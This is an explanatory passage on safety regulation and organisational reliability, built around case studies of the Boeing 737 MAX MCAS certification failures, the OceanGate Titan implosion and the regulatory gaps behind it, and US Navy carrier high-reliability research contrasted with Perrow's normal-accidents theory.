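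According to minutes of a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the internal approval with the request to the FAA.

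The aircraft's approved design also included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of the fleet it did not work, because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing found this out in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell its customers. A manual it supplied to Lion Air a year later still described the alert as if it worked.

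### The two flights

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down, and the two pilots struggled until a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening. He told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The following morning a new crew faced the same fault without knowing about the switches. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control.

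On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots what to do if the stabiliser moves when it should not. The order did not mention MCAS. It addressed the hazard at the procedural level of the hierarchy of controls and left the software unchanged.

Four months later the left sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft began giving false readings just after take-off. MCAS activated four times in the six-minute flight. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary account, the crew cut power to the stabiliser but could not then turn it by hand, and they apparently restored the power. JATR explained that the procedure could fail because, once the power is off, pilots have to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, and the force needed grows with speed and with how far the stabiliser has already moved. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that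 force.

### Four seconds to react

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to stop a false activation of MCAS. Under FAA guidance, test pilots allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before they respond. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would also respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct.

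The stabiliser would move the full 2.5 degrees in ten seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing ever told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required it to.

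JATR found no studies that supported the four-second response time. A NASA experiment had measured much longer response times in working airline pilots, even for events they were expecting. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, whereas the Lion Air crew faced several alarms at once and had no description of MCAS in their manual.

Other parts of the assessment were weak too:

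- Boeing judged several false activations to be no worse than one, on the assumption that the pilot would fully correct the stabiliser after each.
- In its analysis of combined failures, Boeing considered only the worst case for the sensors, in which one gives no reading and the other gives a false one. It already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not redo the analysis after adding MCAS. It therefore missed that one false sensor, a much likelier event than two failures together, had become far more dangerous.
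- Boeing rated a false activation as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. It reached this figure partly by multiplying by one in a thousand, for the chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range. With that factor, a system that failed one time in ten thousand would pass. The panel thought the FAA had meant the one in a thousand for choosing test flights. In any case, both aircraft were in an ordinary climb when MCAS first acted.

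### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every new airliner, and American law lets it delegate some of the work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose employees to judge whether its designs met the rules. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to represent the FAA.

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and delegated more as the project went on. JATR found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for itself but later delegated them too.

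Delegation gives the regulator access to people who know the aircraft far better than outsiders, but they have to be willing and able to pass on what they know. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who replied said they perceived "undue pressure". Under Boeing's procedures, they were to try to settle any doubts inside the company before going to the FAA. The House committee found that at least four delegated employees knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. One who raised concerns in 2016 about repeated activation and false sensor data let them drop after colleagues dismissed them, and the FAA never heard of them.

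The FAA's understanding of MCAS was out of date. Boeing's last documented safety analysis covered version C of the software requirements, which included only high-speed movements. Engineers added low-speed movements in version D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with version E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the analysis did not need revising. The certification plans did not describe the change either, and information about MCAS was spread across several documents sent to different groups in the FAA.

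A rule on modified aircraft made this easier to miss. For a new version of an old design, the FAA checks what has changed and the areas the change affects. Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so nobody had to reassess them even though they affected MCAS. JATR recommended extending the check to "areas affecting a change".

The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If the FAA's specialists had understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move by pulling on the control column. Nobody can test this, just as nobody can test INSAG's belief that an outside review would have found the faults at Chernobyl. The panel's belief is more convincing,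 though, because the concerns were already in writing at Boeing and the regulator would have needed only access to them.

### Compliant and unsafe

After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had met the FAA's regulations. The House committee argued that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the system for approving it is "fundamentally flawed".

JATR was less sure that the aircraft was compliant. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in treating the MAX as a modified 737 rather than a new type, but it asked the FAA to review compliance with three other rules, including those on stalls. The panel could not determine whether MCAS counted as a system for identifying a stall. If it did, its dependence on one sensor conflicted with the FAA's guidance.

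The FAA needed better rules if the MAX complied with the existing ones, but may only have needed better enforcement if it did not. There is evidence for both problems. The untested assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from the FAA's own guidance, so stricter enforcement would not have corrected it. But Boeing ignored its own instructions for safe design, which, like the hierarchy of controls, ranked reliance on pilots last. The alert that didn't work also violated the aircraft's approved design, although the FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety.

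Christopher Hart, who chaired the panel, wrote that compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety", because complex systems interact in ways that rules do not foresee. He also noted that under the existing process, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash in 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. This record is a reason to repair certification rather than abandon it, though it also reflects maintenance, training and air traffic control.

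### Disagreements over delegation and the pilots

JATR regarded delegation as normal, since most aviation authorities use it, and thought that delegating more work does not by itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays involved. It asked for more experienced FAA engineers and freer contact with Boeing's delegated staff. The House committee thought the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest and described the FAA's relationship with Boeing as regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it oversaw. It cited cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. More engineers would not solve that problem, because the specialists in those cases had already done their job.

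Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the single sensor and the information missing from the manuals, as well as the badly calibrated replacement sensor, the incomplete log entry and the crew's handling of the alarms. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that the report should have said the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

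The House committee largely defended the pilots. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain more than 5,500. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the committee that pilots must be able to handle emergencies but that designers should not set "inadvertent traps" for them.

A more skilful crew might have saved either aircraft, so the American objection may be correct. But on the flight before the Lion Air crash, two qualified pilots needed a third to identify the fault, which suggests how hard the design made it for pilots to respond. Even if a more skilful crew had done so, the next crew to get a false reading would have faced the same software.

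### Repairs to the aircraft and to certification

In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX fly again. Its summary of the review (FAA, 2021) lists the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands after a reset as the first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and stops MCAS from acting if they differ too much. MCAS also now pushes the nose down only once for each high angle of attack, and never further than pilots can counter with the control column. This limit on how far it can push is the most dependable change, because it limits the harm even if both sensors are wrong. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

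In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates any finding of compliance. It must also approve the employees a company chooses to act for the FAA, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them. These provisions closely match the failures in the MAX's certification. An FAA engineer who asked for the basis of the four-second assumption about pilots' reactions would have found none, but would have learned of the ten-second test only if Boeing had disclosed it.

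The law also set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Every Boeing airliner except the 737 already had one. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for two further versions of the MAX. In exchange, it required Boeing to add a third, calculated source of angle-of-attack data to both versions and to the MAX aircraft already flying.

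Supervision of Boeing's delegated staff remained a concern. In February 2024, a group of experts created by the law reported that Boeing's senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, and that delegated staff could still face retaliation. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out four bolts.

The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for new MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design. A careful check against that design might have caught the sensor alert that did not work, but not MCAS, which was part of the design the FAA had approved.

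## The Titan submersible: a new design outside the rules

Unlike the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, the submersible Titan carried paying passengers for three seasons without any certificate. On 18 June 2023 it imploded 3,346 metres down in the North Atlantic, on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, and all five people inside died. The pilot was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the American company that had designed and built the vessel. Three of the others were passengers. OceanGate normally charged passengers $250,000 each.

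The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation reported in August 2025. The press release, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2025), names OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the primary contributing factors. It lists a toxic workplace culture, weak rules for submersibles and novel vessels, and an ineffective whistleblower process as other factors. The full *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2025), however, includes among its eight primary causes the firing of senior staff and the threat of more firings, which discouraged people from raising safety concerns. The two documents therefore leave it unclear whether culture was a primary cause.

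### Why the hull failed

Submersibles that dive below about 1,000 metres usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. A sphere typically holds no more than three people. OceanGate wanted to carry five, in a hull light enough to ship cheaply, and it could not afford a deep submersible from an established builder. It therefore built a cylinder of carbon fibre and resin, five inches (13 cm) thick, and glued titanium end pieces to it.

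The manufacturer built the cylinder in five layers, bonded with adhesive. When the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined an offcut from the hull's manufacture, it found wrinkles in the fibres and gaps in the adhesive. OceanGate had never tested the material's strength and relied on assumed values. It also told the firm that analysed the hull not to study fatigue, the weakening from repeated loading. It therefore did not know how many dives the hull could survive.

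There was reason to worry, because OceanGate's first hull had cracked and the company had scrapped it after 49 dives. OceanGate tested the replacement four times in a pressure tank and on 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres. The company then took passengers in the submersible to the Titanic, at about 3,800 metres.

The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) blames the company's inadequate engineering process for the implosion. According to The Maritime Executive, the agency found that the hull's layers had peeled apart. This is a known cause of buckling, because separated layers resist bending much less than bonded ones. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) similarly concludes that the cylinder probably failed progressively, as damage accumulated with each dive.

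The investigators cannot say exactly where the hull gave way. The Marine Board thought it was either the forward glued joint or the carbon fibre near it. Either failure would have resulted from the choice of materials and the way OceanGate joined them.

### The warning that OceanGate recorded

To deal with the uncertainty about how long the hull would last, OceanGate monitored it. It used eight acoustic sensors to listen for breaking fibres and strain gauges to measure how far the hull deformed under pressure. A screen showed the pilot green, yellow or red, and red meant that he should abandon the dive. This approach had some basis, since scale models and the first hull had made loud noises in the test tank before they failed. But OceanGate never tested a full-size hull to destruction, so it could not know how much warning the noises would give. A Boeing engineer told the Marine Board that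 buckling would not necessarily trigger an alert. Rush set the alert thresholds himself, and none of his employees could explain how he chose them.

On 15 July 2022, as Titan neared the surface at the end of Dive 80, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. All five working acoustic sensors recorded it, and the strain readings jumped at the same moment. (The other three acoustic sensors were not working, and probably still weren't in 2023.) The director of engineering noticed the jump and told Rush, who decided that the vessel had shifted in its frame. Nobody removed the lining to inspect the hull. The U.S. Coast Guard investigators concluded that the hull's innermost layer had torn away from the next one.

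The data from the following dives supported this. In a sound hull, strain increases in proportion to depth, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. On Dives 81 to 83, the line was curved in the first few hundred metres. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which hid the change, but the damage was obvious when investigators plotted the same readings against depth.

There was also a warning sign that did not take special expertise in carbon fibre to see. Rush had said publicly that if a hull went quiet and then became noisy again, that would mean danger. The company's own dive log showed that the hull went quiet during the 2021 season and was much noisier in 2022.

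OceanGate then left Titan uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland from July 2022 until February 2023, although the storage yard had quoted $1,750 for a cover. Water in the hull may have frozen and widened the gaps. In 2023 the company hired a cheaper support ship and towed Titan behind it for more than 2,900 nautical miles. The sensors recorded only during dives, so it is unknown how much the storage or the towing contributed.

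### How OceanGate stayed outside independent checks

A classification society is a private body that writes technical rules for ships and checks vessels against them. It reviews the design, certifies the materials, inspects construction and keeps examining the vessel in service. Owners usually pay for this voluntarily, though many governments and insurers rely on it. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) has classed about 100 submersibles since the 1960s. These include OceanGate's first, the steel-hulled Antipodes, but OceanGate never asked ABS to class Titan.

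American law requires a Coast Guard certificate for any submersible that carries even one paying passenger. The Coast Guard certified passenger submersibles only to 150 feet (46 metres), roughly the limit for a rescue diver, so a trip to the Titanic could not have qualified however strong the hull was. For its earlier submersibles, OceanGate used a less demanding category, the oceanographic research vessel, for which the Coast Guard could issue a letter without an inspection. The company called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", and passed some of their payments through a non-profit foundation. Some Coast Guard offices objected and others approved.

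OceanGate did not request the letter for Titan. It asked the Bahamas about registration in 2019, learned that the country required classification, and did not reply. Titan therefore had no flag and dived in international waters. The main treaty on safety at sea covers passenger ships only if they carry more than 12 passengers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, has guidelines for passenger submersibles, but they are not binding unless a country adopts them.

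So some rules were missing and others were not enforced. The Marine Board held that US law still applied because an American company owned the vessel. The board would have recommended enforcement investigations, including one into the missing certificate, if OceanGate had stayed in business. In 2017, an employee who served in the Coast Guard reserve had warned Rush that the Titanic dives would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush replied that he would operate outside the Coast Guard's jurisdiction.

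The government also missed a chance to intervene. In 2018 OceanGate fired its director of marine operations after he wrote a report criticizing the vessel. He filed a complaint under the Seaman's Protection Act, which protects mariners who report dangers. OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator that handles such complaints, did not investigate in time or coordinate properly with the Coast Guard. The board thought early action might have led OceanGate to comply or to abandon the Titanic trips. That is plausible, although Rush's later conduct suggests he would have looked for another way around the rules.

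### What classification would have required

ABS's rules list the metals that a builder may use for a crewed pressure hull, and carbon fibre is not among them. DNV, another large society, does not consider the material suitable for heavy compression. Neither has ever classed a submersible with such a hull. A builder with an unlisted material can, however, ask the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) to approve a special case. Its guidelines for prototypes include these tests:

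- Three full-size hulls must each withstand six times the maximum working pressure. A builder can use fewer hulls or lower pressures if a hull also passes a test of sustained pressure lasting up to 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months.
- A full-size hull must go through repeated cycles of working pressure. The number of dives allowed is then half the number of cycles tested, minus 1,000.
- The hull that will carry people must withstand one and a half times the working pressure for an hour.
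- An independent body must witness the tests.

The second test would have given OceanGate the number it lacked. To get approval for 100 dives, the company would have had to put a hull through 2,200 cycles, but it ran only four tank tests on the final hull.

These requirements largely solve the problem of regulating a design that no rule covers. A performance-based test works for any material, whereas a list of approved materials excludes every unfamiliar one, whether or not it is dangerous. The Coast Guard has a looser version, in which the owner of a novel vessel proposes standards and officials judge whether they are as safe as the normal rules. This requires officials who understand the vessel, but the Marine Board found that the Coast Guard had no dedicated expertise in submersibles.

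The tests were also very demanding for a small company. Six times the pressure at 4,000 metres is about 35,000 pounds per square inch, more than twice the pressure at the bottom of the deepest ocean trench. By 2023 OceanGate was so short of money that it asked staff to postpone their pay. It probably could not have afforded to build and test the several hulls needed to find out whether its design was safe.

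### The argument that rules hold back new designs

OceanGate explained its position in a 2019 blog post, *Why Isn't TITAN Classed?*, which the U.S. Coast Guard report summarises. The company argued that operators cause most marine accidents and that classification does not check how they behave on each dive. It said that approval of a new design can take years, and that bringing outsiders up to speed is "anathema" to rapid innovation. It also said that a classification society inspects a vessel once a year at best, whereas OceanGate monitored its hull constantly.

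The first point is partly right, since the Nimrod and Texas City cases show how much an organisation affects safety after the design is finished. But the accident figures come mostly from vessels whose structure had already been checked. If classification works, weak hulls seldom reach the sea, and most of the remaining accidents will involve operators. A low share of hull failures among checked vessels is therefore weak evidence about the safety of an unchecked one.

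The third point does not hold for Dive 80, because constant monitoring only helps if somebody qualified reads the results and can stop the next dive. Annual inspection would also have had limits. Titan dived again within days of the bang, long before a yearly survey would have been due, and damage between the hull's layers does not show on the surface. But a surveyor would have had 11 months to examine the hull before the fatal dive, and would have needed more than a visual check.

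The second point is the strongest. Submersible operators told the Marine Board that the 150-foot limit discouraged new passenger services and might push companies to break the rules. The board responded by making a review of the guidance its first recommendation. Its chair, Jason Neubauer, said that operators with new concepts need "clear options". But OceanGate objected to testing as much as to delay. The maker of its first viewport had certified the window only to 650 metres, and offered a design that met the standard and would fit the same seat. Rush kept the non-standard window because it gave a better view. The window was probably not what failed, and OceanGate later replaced it after someone dropped it. But choosing the compliant design would not have held back the carbon-fibre hull.

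The board calls the safety record of classed submersibles strong, but it gives no accident rate, and the industry is small, with only 30 submersibles now in class with ABS. The record comes from submersibles that combined independent checks with well-understood metal hulls, so it cannot show how safe a classed carbon-fibre hull would be. It does show that people could visit the deep sea without accepting OceanGate's risks.

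Passengers could in principle accept the risk themselves, but OceanGate's waiver did not inform them well enough to do so. It mentioned death nine times and stated that no regulator had certified the vessel. It also said that the submersible had made fewer than 90 dives, but that figure included the dives of a scrapped hull, and the hull in use had made 35. Few passengers would have been able to judge a carbon-fibre hull even with accurate numbers.

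At a conference in 2022, Rush admitted that people who depart from established practice find it hard to judge how far they have gone, which is a good reason for outside review.

### The hull and the missing check

The case for design is that the people on the dive would probably have survived in a proven titanium sphere, even though the company was badly run. OceanGate also operated two steel-hulled submersibles under the same chief executive, who evaded the rules with those as well, and neither hull failed. The comparison is limited because one submersible was rated to only about 300 metres and the other to 500.

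But OceanGate had decided against a proven sphere because of cost and seating, and somebody had to be able to overrule that decision. In 2019 its first director of engineering did so by refusing to sign off the damaged first hull, which kept it from going to the Titanic that year. Rush was angry and dismissed him. When a later director left in early 2023, Rush did not fill the post, so nobody inside the company had the authority to refuse.

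A sign-off is an ordinary procedural control, low in the hierarchy of controls, and it probably saved lives in 2019. It stopped working because the man it restrained could remove it. The main advantage of an outside check is that the people it restrains cannot remove it, but they can avoid it unless it is compulsory. A classification society cannot refuse a vessel that nobody submits, so the knowledge of carbon fibre at ABS and DNV made no difference to Titan.

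### What has changed since

The Coast Guard announced 17 safety recommendations, but the report lists 14, plus two administrative ones. The most important would require every submersible that an American company builds, owns or operates to meet a recognised classification society's standards if it carries anyone other than its owner. Other recommendations would stop submersibles from using the research-vessel category, require federal registration, dive plans and voice communication, and add specialists in novel vessels. The board also wants the IMO's guidelines to become compulsory.

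The NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard commission an expert panel on these vessels and then base regulations on its findings (Ali, Sweeney and Deliso, 2025, *NTSB blames OceanGate's 'inadequate engineering process' for Titan implosion in final report*). The NTSB also supports making the IMO guidelines compulsory, according to gCaptain.

By August 2025, most of the completed changes were administrative. OSHA now sends every complaint under the Seaman's Protection Act to a Coast Guard mailbox that duty staff monitor, and the two agencies have trained investigators together. The Coast Guard also reviewed its search for Titan. The Coast Guard's Commandant decides which of the remaining recommendations to pursue, and the proposed requirements would then need new regulations.

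Canada, whose port and ships OceanGate used, went somewhat further. Its transport department had known that Titan was operating from St John's, but not that it was unregistered, and had never inspected it. In April 2026 the department issued a bulletin that sets out requirements for passenger submersibles and asks operators to report dives. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada pointed out that such bulletins are not enforceable. The board made six recommendations, including one to make the IMO guidelines binding on any crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, dives in Canadian waters or works from a Canadian ship. That rule would have covered Titan even in international waters, because the Canadian ship Polar Prince towed it out.

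## Aircraft carriers and submarines: safety through organisation and strict checking

At OceanGate, nobody could stop a dive once Stockton Rush had dismissed the people who objected. On a US Navy aircraft carrier, the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt flying, and Navy inspectors can keep a submarine in port. These powers make the Navy the best-known evidence for the view that safety comes from organisation. Carrier crews rely on watching one another and adapting, while the submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies on written evidence and audits.

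### What researchers saw on the flight deck

In the mid-1980s three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed likely to have disasters but did not. Todd La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine pilot, Gene Rochlin had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts taught at the business school. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, soon joined them. They studied air traffic control, a Californian power company and two aircraft carriers, the Enterprise and the Carl Vinson. According to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011), they picked organisations they already believed to be highly reliable and did not set out to test that belief.

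Over three years the researchers joined the ships for five to ten days at a time and watched from the deck, the bridge and the tower. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they soon found formal interviews and questionnaires of little use, because those methods rely on researchers already knowing roughly what is going on.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes three habits that seemed to explain the crews' success, one of which was redundant checking. A landing aircraft catches a steel cable with a hook, and machinery below deck absorbs the energy. The crew must set that machinery for the weight of each aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook out, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. Four teams in separate compartments each set one machine, and as many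 as a dozen people elsewhere on the ship listen for mistakes. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong one.

Experienced crew thought six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in 20 years. The researchers estimated the rate at about one in a million settings. That estimate relies partly on memory, because the Navy did not record errors caught in time.

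The second habit was to let people act without waiting for orders. A carrier has a steep formal chain of command, but flight operations moved too fast for it. Any sailor on deck who saw a danger was required to suspend flying without asking permission. Superiors might review the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor who was wrong and often publicly congratulated one who was right. Officers also planned the next day's flying mostly by negotiating with each other, and gave direct orders only when they could not agree.

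The third was constant rehearsal. Nearly the whole crew changes every 40 months, so almost everybody is learning one job while teaching another. Long-serving petty officers carry much of the knowledge from ship to ship. Written manuals record past errors and forbid the actions that caused them, but give little guidance on running the whole ship smoothly. Before each deployment the crew therefore practises for many weeks, first with single aircraft and then with more. On one carrier the Navy shortened this period by two weeks to save money, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

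Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such observations into five principles for high-reliability organisations (HROs):

- Preoccupation with failure: treat small errors as signs of larger trouble.
- Reluctance to simplify: distrust the easy explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations: know what is happening on the front line now.
- Commitment to resilience: prepare to contain errors as well as prevent them.
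- Deference to expertise: in an emergency, let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

Hospitals have adopted these ideas widely, and some researchers now propose them for AI companies.

### Design changes and procedures in the accident record

The carriers that the Berkeley group boarded were far safer than those of a generation earlier. In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 crew, a rate well above 50 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, according to Rubel (2010), in *The U.S. Navy’s Transition to Jets*. Navy Times' *Navy safety boss grapples with 14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015) gives later figures for Class A mishaps, the most serious category, which includes deaths and destroyed aircraft:

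| Period | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
| --- | --- |
| 1954 | Well above 50 |
| 1980–2000 | 2.55 |
| Ten years to 2014 | 1.10 |
| 2014 | 1.69 |

At the 1954 rate, the Navy would have had more than 400 serious accidents in 2014, but it had 14. The accident categories may not match exactly, but that would not explain such a large difference.

Some of the improvement came from redesigning the ships. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* (1980) reports general agreement that three British inventions made carrier flying safer. The angled deck matters most for this argument. On a straight deck, an aircraft that missed every cable kept going towards the aircraft parked at the bow. On an angled deck, the landing strip points off to one side, so a pilot who misses can take off again. This design is near the top of the hierarchy of controls because it removes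 an obstacle and needs nobody to check anything. The mirror landing system shows pilots whether they are too high or too low, and the steam catapult gives heavy jets enough speed to fly. The US Navy adopted all three in the 1950s. The Naval History and Heritage Command's chronology records 254 launches in one series of steam-catapult trials in 1954, the year of the heavy losses.

In 1961 the Navy began to write a standard operating manual for each type of aircraft. Until then, pilots had learned much of their technique from individual instructors. Rubel, a former naval aviator, says that most accidents involved some error by the crew. He argues that the culture changed more than a decade after the technology did, and that many people died because of the delay.

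The dates are not enough to separate the two explanations. *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011) reports that the Navy cut its rate of major accidents by more than half between 1958 and 1963. The rate began to fall three years before the standard manuals were introduced, so the manuals cannot explain all of the drop. Carriers were also receiving angled decks in the same decade. Robert Dunn, a retired vice admiral, favours the organisational explanation. According to the introduction to his talk in Pritzker Military Museum & Library's *Vice Admiral Robert Dunn transcript*, his book credits leadership, lessons from accidents and near misses, and better training, maintenance and supply.

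Rubel's dates suggest a larger role for the aircraft. He thinks the Navy mastered jets only in the late 1980s, when its accident rate fell to the Air Force's, and he notes that the F/A-18 Hornet was then arriving in large numbers. Earlier jets had unreliable engines and were hard to fly. Of the 1,261 F-8 Crusaders built, 1,106 had accidents, and enemy fire caused few of the losses. A better test than comparing years would be to compare carriers that received an angled deck early with those that received one later, while both followed the same procedures.

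If Rubel is right about the late 1980s, the Navy still had a higher accident rate than the Air Force while the Berkeley researchers were presenting its carriers as a model. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because landing on a ship is harder than landing on an airfield and they were describing the flight deck, not every naval flight. But it shows that an organisation can still lose many aircraft even if a crew sets a machine correctly a million times.

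### Whether accidents are inevitable

The Berkeley group was partly answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. He meant systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects the others, leaving no time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, so people should not build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

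He also doubted that safety devices could solve the problem, because each one adds complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to favour the HRO researchers, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm, which also rang at other bases. At one of them, in Wisconsin, a faulty alarm circuit instead gave the signal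 for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The alarms had been connected as a precaution, but the connection spread the error to other bases.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that Sagan's cases fit either theory, since a reader can conclude that the system was lucky or that it had enough defences to survive its mistakes. Near misses alone cannot show which theory is right, because neither predicts how many there should be.

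They also find Perrow's categories unreliable. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet both have had few accidents given the danger involved. He classed manufacturing as low-risk, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted he might have inferred a system's complexity partly from how often it failed, which would make his argument circular.

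Their main objection is that engineers choose how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so a mistake in one place seldom spreads before somebody corrects it. On a smaller scale, the angled deck gives a pilot who misses the cables a clear path to take off again, which the straight deck did not. Perrow's two properties are therefore useful warnings for a designer, but they do not show that accidents in a whole industry are inevitable.

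### Objections to high-reliability research

Nancy Leveson argues that these researchers confuse reliability with safety. An operator who breaks a rule to prevent an accident is unreliable but safe, so an organisation that rewards reliability could punish the right decision.

The definition of a high-reliability organisation (HRO) is also disputed. In 1990 Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that nearly every organisation would meet this test. A refinery that could explode on any day and did so once in 30 years would have avoided disaster about 11,000 times. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity, and they note that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

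Leveson and colleagues think the organisations studied were special cases in three ways. First, their technology was well understood. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote that HROs operated with "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work and relatively stable processes. Second, local authority is safe on a carrier because of the surroundings. A sailor who stops a landing can only make the ship safer, since the pilot goes round again over an empty sea, but a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of a departing aircraft. Third, the researchers watched peacetime exercises, in which a captain could delay flying with little consequence.

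Rochlin and colleagues' account weakens the first and third objections. They wrote that probably nobody in the Navy knew every task on a carrier, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of nearly full knowledge. The shortened training period shows that there was also pressure in peacetime. Dulac and colleagues treat the grounding of the Enterprise on a rock as evidence that combat affects performance, but Rochlin and colleagues reported that it happened off San Diego and suspected that the Navy had contributed by combining two exercises into one.

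On stability, however, the accident record supports Leveson. Between 1945 and 1959, 22 new Navy fighters made their first flights, compared with only five over the next 46 years. Accidents in the earlier period were appalling. The Navy already had the same ranks, traditions and petty officers, but it could not keep its pilots safe while the technology was changing that fast. The habits that the Berkeley group admired had formed over decades, around equipment that changed more slowly.

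Recent accidents are relevant to the peacetime objection. The Navy's rate of serious flight accidents in 2025 was its highest in 11 years (Everstine, 2025, *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*). Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* links part of the increase to the combat deployment of the carrier Harry S. Truman, whose strike group lost one jet to friendly fire and another when it overshot a landing. Combat is not the whole explanation, because two of the other crashes happened near Mount Rainier and San Diego.

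The HRO researchers accepted some of the criticism. Roberts concedes that most studies still choose organisations that the researchers think are highly reliable. Such studies cannot show that the habits cause the safety, because nobody has checked whether unsafe organisations have the same habits. Rochlin disliked the name and would have preferred "reliability-seeking", which describes an effort rather than an achievement. La Porte presented the work as continuing Perrow's rather than competing with it.

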